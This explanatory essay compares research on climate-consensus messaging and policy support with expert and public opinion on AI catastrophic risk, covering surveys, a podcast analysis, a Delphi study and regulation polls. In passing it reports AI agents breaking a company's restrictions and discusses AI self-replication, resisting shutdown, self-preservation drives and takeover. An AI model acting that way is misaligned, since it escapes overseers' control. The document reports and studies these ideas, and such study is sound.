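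Landrum and Slater's criticism of the survey question is stronger. Van der Linden and colleagues asked whether "people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change". Someone can answer "much more" and still vote against a carbon fee like the one most Washington State voters rejected in 2018. Landrum and Slater suggest that the answer may be just another attitude to climate change. If so, the studies hardly measured support for remedies. Rode and colleagues' near-zero result for policy support is consistent with that.

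Such a large change in people's estimates may have so little effect because many people already thought a consensus existed. Landrum and Slater report that when Landrum and others asked what share of scientists must agree before there is a consensus, the average answer was 62%. In the 2019 replication, participants put agreement among climate scientists at 67% before they saw any message. Learning that agreement was higher than they had supposed may therefore have given many of them little reason to change their minds.

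Even the small gains may not last. Kahan describes an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message made people think human-caused climate change was more likely but did not increase their support for climate policies. Six months later, the change in belief was no longer detectable. Belief in climate change may also be easier to weaken than to strengthen. In Rode and colleagues' meta-analysis, messages designed to weaken it, such as misinformation, had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, more than three times that of messages designed to strengthen it.

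The results of these experiments are compatible with belief influencing support for climate policy. The messages raised belief by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if support rose exactly as much, the increase would be hard to distinguish from zero. The experiments show that a short message can't create much agreement on climate science, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a country's sceptics really changed their minds.

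### The 2026 megastudy

Many of the older experiments were small, and each used its own questions, so their results are hard to compare. A megastudy tests many messages on one large sample with the same questions. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) is one such study. A journal accepted its plan in August 2023, before the results were known, which made it harder to report only the analyses that worked.

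The researchers first ran five replications of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. *How to talk about climate change across political divides*, from the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment, reports that messages about scientific consensus did the most to convince people that the world had warmed over the past century, but moved them only a few points. Voelkel compares such a message to one session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change but doesn't cure the patient.

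The messages worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. This is some evidence against theories that predict each side needs its own message, such as solution aversion. Campbell and Kay co-authored the megastudy, but summaries of it give no separate result for a message based on their work, so it can't count as a successful or failed replication of their climate experiment.

Another megastudy found larger effects when it tested ways of getting people to campaign for climate action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 interventions among 31,324 Americans, measuring actions such as joining a group or contacting politicians. In the most consistently effective one, participants read about successful campaigns and were told that taking part would make them happier, then wrote about such experiences. It included little about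 the danger, and it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. In the rule for backing a remedy, this is an attempt to raise *e*, the share of the risk that action removes, rather than *p*, the probability of harm. But because the intervention also appealed to personal happiness, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from believing that action works. It was also the most effective intervention among Democrats, many of whom presumably needed a reason to act more than they needed persuading about the risk.

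### Which climate measures people support

Concern about the climate does not by itself determine which climate policies people support. *Fair, effective, and affordable* measured support for 54 policies among 14,053 people in 75 societies. Within this same sample, with the same beliefs about the climate, support ranged from 98% for planting trees to 40% for a tax on meat.

The researchers also recorded why people supported or opposed each policy. Each score in the table is the share of people who cited a consideration as a reason for support minus the share who cited it as a reason for opposition. A negative score for fairness means more people cited fairness against the policy than for it.

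| Policy | Support | Fairness | Effectiveness | Cost to households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant trees | 98% | 0.23 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| Tax private jets, yachts and similar luxuries | 91% | 0.03 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Tax businesses on their carbon emissions | 89% | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| Raise taxes on petrol and diesel | 51% | −0.30 | 0.45 | −0.63 |
| Tax the sale of meat | 40% | −0.33 | 0.18 | −0.49 |

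People thought a fuel tax would work about as well as a carbon tax on businesses, yet the carbon tax was 38 points more popular. Businesses would pass some of the carbon tax on to their customers, so the two policies differ less than they appear to. But the fuel tax visibly takes money from ordinary drivers, and people considered it much less fair.

Across all 54 policies, perceived fairness predicted popularity best. A policy that scored one standard deviation higher on fairness was about 10 points more popular, compared with 6 points for effectiveness and 3 for low cost to households. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 15 possible influences on opinion about climate taxes and laws, Bergquist and colleagues had also found that perceived fairness and effectiveness mattered most. Knowledge about climate change mattered little.

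These are correlations, and people may call a policy unfair because they already dislike it. When the researchers adjusted the scores for a policy's popularity, the considerations they measured still explained 72% of the differences in support, down from 86%. The samples were also unrepresentative (the 341 people in the American one had an average age of 23), so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the exact percentages.

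An experiment within the study gives some causal evidence. Some participants read a one-sentence claim about a policy, such as "Experts say this policy is unfair." Critical claims reduced support by more than three times the difference in support associated with one standard deviation of worry about the climate. Favourable claims did not raise support, and on average lowered it slightly. Without disputing the science, an opponent may therefore be able to undo the support gained from years of growing concern with one sentence attacking the policy, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

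### The ozone and carbon treaties

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but when governments signed the treaty, scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. In March 1988 the US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0, and in the same month an international panel concluded that CFCs had caused the hole.

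In 1995 the United Nations' climate panel found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. But in July 1997 the United States Senate, including many senators who accepted the science, voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The United States later signed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions in rich countries, but never ratified it.

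Cutting fossil fuel use was much more expensive than replacing CFCs. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and had no cheap replacement when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997. In a 2007 comparison of the treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing skin cancer. The estimates for Kyoto were $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Kyoto's benefits were small partly because emissions could keep growing in the countries it left out, so the treaty would have removed little of the risk.

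Cheap substitutes may also have made the diagnosis easier to accept. In early March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The reversal is consistent with solution aversion fading as the remedy became affordable, but DuPont may instead have responded to the panel's findings, which had come out in between. The treaties also differed in more than cost, since a handful of companies made most CFCs and almost everyone burns fossil fuels.

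### The clean-energy subsidies of 2022

By 2022 wind and solar power had become much cheaper, and Democrats in Congress chose a remedy that gave people money instead of taxing them. The Inflation Reduction Act provided about $370 billion for energy and climate measures, including tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and home improvements. Its supporters said it would create jobs, cut energy bills and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, as well as emissions. Even so, no Republican in either chamber voted for it. It passed the Senate 51–50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie.

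Much of the investment went to Republican districts, and the law's supporters hoped this would protect it. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their party's leaders to keep some of the credits. But only two House Republicans voted against the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025. It ended the credit for new electric cars that September and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects.

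Agreement on the climate might have saved the subsidies, but Republicans had other reasons to cut them, including paying for the law's tax cuts. The law also treated some clean technologies much better than others. Nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage kept their main credits into the 2030s. Republicans who doubted the case for cutting emissions could still value nuclear and geothermal plants for supplying power around the clock.

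## What AI researchers agree on and where they divide

AI experts agree about most of what current systems can do, and many think catastrophic risks deserve attention. But their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is differ enormously, and those who consider it likely disagree about how to prevent it. Campaigners on AI risk have no figure comparable to the one climate campaigners could give the public, that 97% of climate scientists agree on what is causing global warming.

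### What divides optimists and pessimists

To find where arguments about AI risk diverge, Koçak and colleagues analysed nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews AI researchers, executives and critics, usually for two or three hours. Language models from DeepSeek and Anthropic separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise by type. An OpenAI model then compared the two versions and produced a final one.

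On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 82% of the pairs as inconsistent. They then searched those pairs for the premises on which the speakers clashed. A clash counted as a root if it didn't depend on any other, so settling the roots would settle the other clashes.

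Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, are at opposite extremes in their estimates of the danger. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with engineers first building systems about as smart as a cat and adding safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. He thinks people can use well-behaved systems against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require software with no bugs for a century or more, even as the system rewrites itself, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

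The models identified seven disagreements between the two men, three of which underlie the others. The first is about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. The second is about whether well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable. The third is about whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to each new technology applies to a danger that could kill everyone. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, so different values don't explain their disagreement.

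The table gives the results for all the pairs on existential risk. Disagreements about definitions make up the remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers mentioned facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed about them. Even the 19% probably overstates how much they disagree about the present. For instance, the models classified the dispute over countermeasures as factual, but observing today's AI systems would not settle it.

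The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. A person can accept both arguments, and evidence of faster progress should worry that person a great deal. It should worry optimists less if they rely on other arguments, such as that AI will lack dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved.

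These results describe the guests one podcast host chose, so they can't show how common each view is among researchers. The classification is also uncertain. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from summaries the models had written. They didn't check the later steps, in which the models identified and classified clashes between premises. Values are easiest to miss, because speakers left 42.5% of their evaluations unstated and the models had to infer them.

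Most of the conclusions were also about how dangerous AI is. Values could matter much more in an argument about a pause, where people must weigh a small risk of extinction against a delay in cures.

### Eight weeks of argument

An earlier experiment supports the view that the two sides differ in their forecasts and causal beliefs. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. The worried group were experts on AI or related risks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

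The two groups hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that even these changes were not due to the other side's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

Both the worried participants and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups gave fairly close estimates, 40% and 30%, of the chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction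 or a collapse in population or well-being.

The organisers recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. But 80 hours of reading and discussion moved the median sceptic by only 0.02 percentage points, so a campaign that relies on explaining the arguments will probably not create agreement on the danger.

The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said they would change their estimates if AI systems showed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected one of the best such tests to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030, but that figure averages over the possible results, so an alarming result could move the sceptics much further. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke the company's restrictions is closer to the evidence the sceptics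 described than anything they could have seen in 2023.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like power and survival.

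Field concludes that campaigners should start by teaching these concepts. But the superforecasters learned the arguments and remained unconvinced. People may also learn the concepts because they already worry about AI, and most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a fellowship on AI safety.

In the same survey, experts' beliefs about the danger correlated with their preferences about what to do. On a five-point scale, experts who wanted companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who never wanted anyone to build AGI gave that statement 1.8. People may reasonably want AI sooner because they think it is easy to switch off, or they may believe it is easy to switch off because they want it sooner, which would be solution aversion. As with Campbell and Kay's survey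 of Republicans, the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Agreement on automated research, disagreement on red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide more detailed evidence about remedies in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that do AI research. Such systems could build better successors, which could do the same, until progress no longer needed people. Eleven participants were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, and nine were academics.

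Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants argued that it would make every other risk worse, because it would improve all of AI's abilities at once. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself this way.

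Field and colleagues then asked about red lines, which are limits on what AI may do. If a system crossed one, companies or governments would respond strongly. Participants were split on the idea, and even supporters saw three problems with it.

One difficulty is specifying what a red line forbids. An international statement that the paper quotes would forbid any AI system to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". But programmers already use AI to write and speed up the code that trains new models, and it is unclear whether that counts as self-improvement. A government could instead set a precise threshold, such as a score on a test of research skill. A forecaster in the study objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. The test could flag a harmless system or miss a dangerous one.

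Red lines are also difficult to enforce. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control. Timing is a problem too, because a red line that comes too early could block useful work and one that comes too late does nothing. One company researcher expected that AI would reach any threshold governments set now and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

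Most of these objections are about *e*, the share of the risk that a remedy would remove, so a researcher who holds them is in Ben's position. A workable way to check what companies are doing inside their data centres would probably persuade such a researcher more than further evidence of danger. The worry about surveillance, however, is about the harm a red line could do, and it would remain even if verification became easy.

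Transparency was more popular than red lines. According to the paper's summary, almost all participants favoured it, though the detailed results count only five who clearly preferred it to red lines. Participants' proposals included requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, and giving outsiders more information about models that companies use only internally. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, so without such rules the public might not know these models exist.

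But transparency may only postpone the argument about red lines. If a company reports that AI now does nearly all of its research, the government has to decide whether to stop it, and the researchers who disagreed about red lines will disagree about that too. The government would at least have better information, which is what one participant wanted from compulsory reporting.

Interviewees at companies and universities were also divided. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while many academics expected serious obstacles. Company researchers attributed their confidence to seeing rapid progress firsthand. Other participants pointed out that believers choose to work at these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one PhD student thought that raising the subject in a university meant being "derided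 for being a bit of a crackpot". Each side can therefore explain away the other's opinion, and an outsider can't tell from the opinions alone which group has the better evidence.

The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had already published on the subject, and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They deliberately included critics, but people who think the subject is silly were presumably less likely to spend an hour on it. The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages.

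### Why surveys of experts give such different numbers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. In June and July 2024, the survey asked 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. More answers mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

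The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%, since a single answer could count in more than one category. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because of this split, but still concludes that such fears are a small part of what worries researchers.

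What the question asked matters more than how the answers were sorted. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction may still name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening. The 3.4% figure reflects what researchers think of first and doesn't show how many consider extinction a serious possibility, so it can't justify the advice of O'Donovan and colleagues that policymakers should work on present concerns instead of speculating about future risks.

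An older survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked about extinction directly. The research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023, and half of them put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. A researcher could give that answer and still name some other worry in 2024, as 97% of respondents did.

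Asking researchers directly also creates problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

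The answers to the 2023 survey support the critics' doubts about precision. Each participant saw one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% when the question was about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and 10% when it specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, the figure is only a rough indication that many researchers take the possibility seriously.

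Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. Assuming no new measures against them, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

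The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm to society, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A single hurricane can cause losses that large, so a 20% chance of such a catastrophe is compatible with almost no chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, where estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The higher threshold probably explains much of the difference, though the tournaments also had different participants.

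The answer also depends on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is negligible seldom build careers on preventing it, so such a group will give high estimates. Even so, individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, partly because respondents defined disempowerment differently. The experts in the Delphi study also specialized in AI risk, and rated only the risks they knew about.

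The effect of sampling is easiest to see in surveys with the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two such surveys on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that it should, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The year between the surveys may explain some of the gap.

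| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | 2023 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2023 | Chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Medians 0.12% and 20% |
| 3,718 authors of AI papers (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 2024 | The one thing that worries you most | 3.4% named existential risk |
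| 272 specialists in AI risk (Saeri and colleagues) | 2025 | Chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

A campaigner could cite real results from the last two rows to argue that experts expect disaster, and an opponent could do the same with the third row to argue that they don't. Comparing different rows of this table can't show whether opinion has changed over time, because that requires asking the same kind of people the same question more than once.

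### What the surveys reveal about remedies

Most of these surveys contain little about which measures experts want. The Delphi study comes closest, because its participants also estimated the risks assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Under that assumption, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and from competition between developers from 16.6% to 7%. On average, the experts thought such efforts would remove about 45% of the first risk and nearly 60% of the second.

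Those are estimates of *e*, but not for any particular measure. Saeri and colleagues left the efforts undefined to avoid influencing the answers, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies, such as compulsory testing or an international treaty. They did not ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost, so their call for regulation, liability and compulsory insurance goes beyond what the experts rated.

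The experts largely agreed on who should act. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable but much less responsible. This view rules out leaving people to protect themselves, but it is compatible with both a transparency law and a pause.

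They agreed much less about priorities. Each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, and only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. The 59 safety leaders also disagreed about priorities. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more resources for preventing AI from taking over than those who expected it later.

Some survey questions mix views about the danger with views about the remedy. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. An expert could give that answer because they think the risk is high or because they think leadership in AI is worth little, and only the first reason implies agreement with the pessimists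 about the danger.

### Whether AI has anything like the climate consensus

AI researchers come closest to agreeing that catastrophic risks deserve attention. In Field's 2025 survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still worth worrying about. But a campaigner who quotes the 77% is counting many people who would reject the campaigner's own view of the danger.

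The climate consensus is also about warming that thermometers already record. The equivalent for AI would be a claim about present systems, for example that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers. Experts could probably agree almost unanimously on many such claims, and the podcast interviews suggest that they often already do. But these claims don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. The same difficulty arises in official expert reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, and those that wait for proof may act too late.

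It is also less clear who counts as an expert. Machine learning researchers know how to train models, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how governments respond, how companies compete and how easily an AI could get weapons. Superforecasters know more about predicting events but less about AI. Safety researchers have studied the question most closely, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Any percentage a campaigner offers as the expert view depends on which of these groups the campaigner chose, and an opponent can reasonably ask why.

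Experts' estimates of extinction risk differ so much that even low-cost measures can divide them. The transparency law in the earlier example, which cost 1, would be worth 40 to someone who accepts the worried group's estimate of 20%, but only 0.24 to someone who accepts the sceptics' 0.12%. If reducing extinction risk were the only reason for the law, the sceptic should oppose it.

The sceptic might still support the law for two reasons. It could also help with other dangers, such as the malicious use that many researchers named as their main worry. It would also produce information, which the rule for backing a remedy leaves out. Both groups in the 2023 experiment considered tests for dangerous capabilities among the most useful evidence. Worried participants would become less worried if years of testing found nothing, and sceptics would become more worried if the tests found an AI that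 could copy itself and resist shutdown. Each side therefore has reason to want companies to run such tests and publish the results, even though the two sides expect different results.

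## What the public believes about AI risk and which measures it supports

Most Americans see risks in AI and want the government to regulate it. The share who want to stop its development is much harder to determine, because people's answers depend on which other options a poll offers.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. In June 2026 the institute polled 1,007 likely US voters. Most questions were forced choices, which make respondents pick between two stated options. Three of the options were policies for advanced AI. Mandatory standards would require companies to build in safeguards, such as ones that stop their models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. A temporary ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. With no regulation, users would be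 held responsible for any illegal activity and developers would face no new rules. The institute also asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
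| Ban local data centres or allow them with no AI rules | 57% to 21% for the ban |
| Ban local data centres or allow them with AI rules | 47% to 38% for allowing them |

Support for the temporary ban was therefore either 63% or 21%. A campaigner for a pause could correctly quote the higher figure, and an AI company the lower one.

A voter can give both answers without contradiction. Suppose Dan agrees with Ann from the earlier example that the harm has a 10% chance of happening, but thinks the slowdown would remove 30% of the risk. The slowdown would then prevent an expected loss of 30 at a cost of 20, so Dan prefers it to doing nothing. But the transparency law would prevent an expected loss of 20 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 19 compared with 10 for the slowdown, so he prefers the law. A pollster would count Dan as a supporter of the slowdown if the question compared it with doing nothing,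 and as an opponent if the question compared it with the law.

Dan would want both the law and the slowdown. Once the law had reduced the danger to 8%, the slowdown would still prevent a loss of 24, which is more than it costs. Similarly, Congress could set standards for existing models and ban more powerful ones, but these questions didn't offer that combination. Some of the 66% who preferred standards might also accept a ban. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which comes close to a temporary ban.

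Support for banning data centres fell by 19 points when the alternative to a ban included rules. Those rules covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining, so it isn't clear which rules changed people's answers. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres. That figure doesn't show how many would still object if the data centres came with rules they liked.

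The institute sometimes reports a result without the alternative that respondents were offered. For example, it writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with AI rules. Those figures can't come from the question that offered a regulated data centre or a ban, because only 47% of all voters chose the data centre in that question. They presumably come from a question that offered a regulated or an unregulated data centre, with no option to reject both.

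### Problems with the wording and the sample

The AI Policy Institute favours regulation of advanced AI, and it wrote and ran the survey itself. It says it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the question that produced the 78% to 8% result had no counterargument. The description of standards mentions bioweapons and loss of human control, while the description of no regulation mentions no benefits, such as faster medical research. In another question, voters read that government testing of AI models could give officials too much influence over companies and slow American development. Support for testing was 59% to 23%, a clear but much smaller majority.

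The description of standards also assumes that they would work. It says that models "would have to incorporate guardrails" that prevent them from evading human control, but AI researchers disagree about whether anyone knows how to build such guardrails. If nobody does, a law that strictly required them would amount to a ban. In the rule for backing a remedy, *e* is the share of the risk that the remedy removes, and the question's wording implies a high *e* before voters say whether they like the remedy. Voters who heard about the disagreement might choose the ban more often, or might decide that neither option was worth having.

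The largest majorities came when voters were given a statement and could only agree, disagree or say they weren't sure. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Voters weren't told what the switch would be or what it would cost. An off switch could mean anything from a company's ability to withdraw a model to government control over the chips that run it, and people who want the first may oppose the second.

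On another statement, 84% agreed that losing control of more powerful AI is a serious risk and that Congress should see that it is dealt with. This combines a claim about risk with a remedy. Someone who sees a serious risk but distrusts Congress can't answer accurately, nor can someone who considers the risk small but wants Congress to look into it. The result therefore can't show whether voters agree about the danger, the remedy or both.

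People also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough estimate of this effect. In a 2023 survey, 1,099 American adults rated the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the average was 4.90 for the "support" version and 3.40 for the "oppose" version. If people had answered consistently, the two averages would have added up to 8, but they added up to 8.30. The tendency to agree therefore raised each average by about 0.15, roughly a sixth of the apparent lean towards regulation in the "support" version. An effect of that size could create a narrow majority, but it wouldn't overturn one of 84%.

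The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join. The margin of error of 4.2 points accounts for chance but not for differences between people who join such panels and other voters. In 2023 the institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of the questions with identical wording, and the results were similar. This makes it less likely that the choice of panel skewed the results, but it doesn't test whether the wording did.

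A September poll with a better sample supports the broad result. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The two polls differ on age. In the institute's poll, only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But one question was about excitement and the other about speed, and a young person can enjoy using AI and still think it is developing too fast.

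### What people would give up for safety

A respondent can say that human control, economic growth and a lead over China are all very important, but a government may have to choose between them. The Politico Poll included a question about such a choice in September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Many, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping the lead.

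Most of these people accept at least part of the case that AI is dangerous. They disagree partly about the downsides of slowing it down, and further evidence of danger may not settle that. Someone who fears that China would take the lead, for example, might change their mind if China agreed to slow down too. But people who see a 1% chance of extinction and people who see a 50% chance could both choose "a real possibility", so some of the disagreement about slowing down may still be about how great the danger is.

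A conjoint experiment measures such trade-offs more systematically. Researchers show people pairs of proposals that differ in several features and ask which they prefer. Because the features vary at random, the researchers can work out how much each one affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from harm by AI or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

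People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. That means they chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. In roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The other two features mattered much less. People preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, by about 3 points each.

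The experiment's 60–40 preference is far weaker than the one in the AI Policy Institute's American poll, where 69% of voters said the government should focus on reviewing AI for safety and 19% said it should focus on helping companies develop it quickly. The samples and wording differ, but the experiment's preference also looks weaker because there was no "not sure" option and many respondents weren't reading carefully. In the United States, 44% failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

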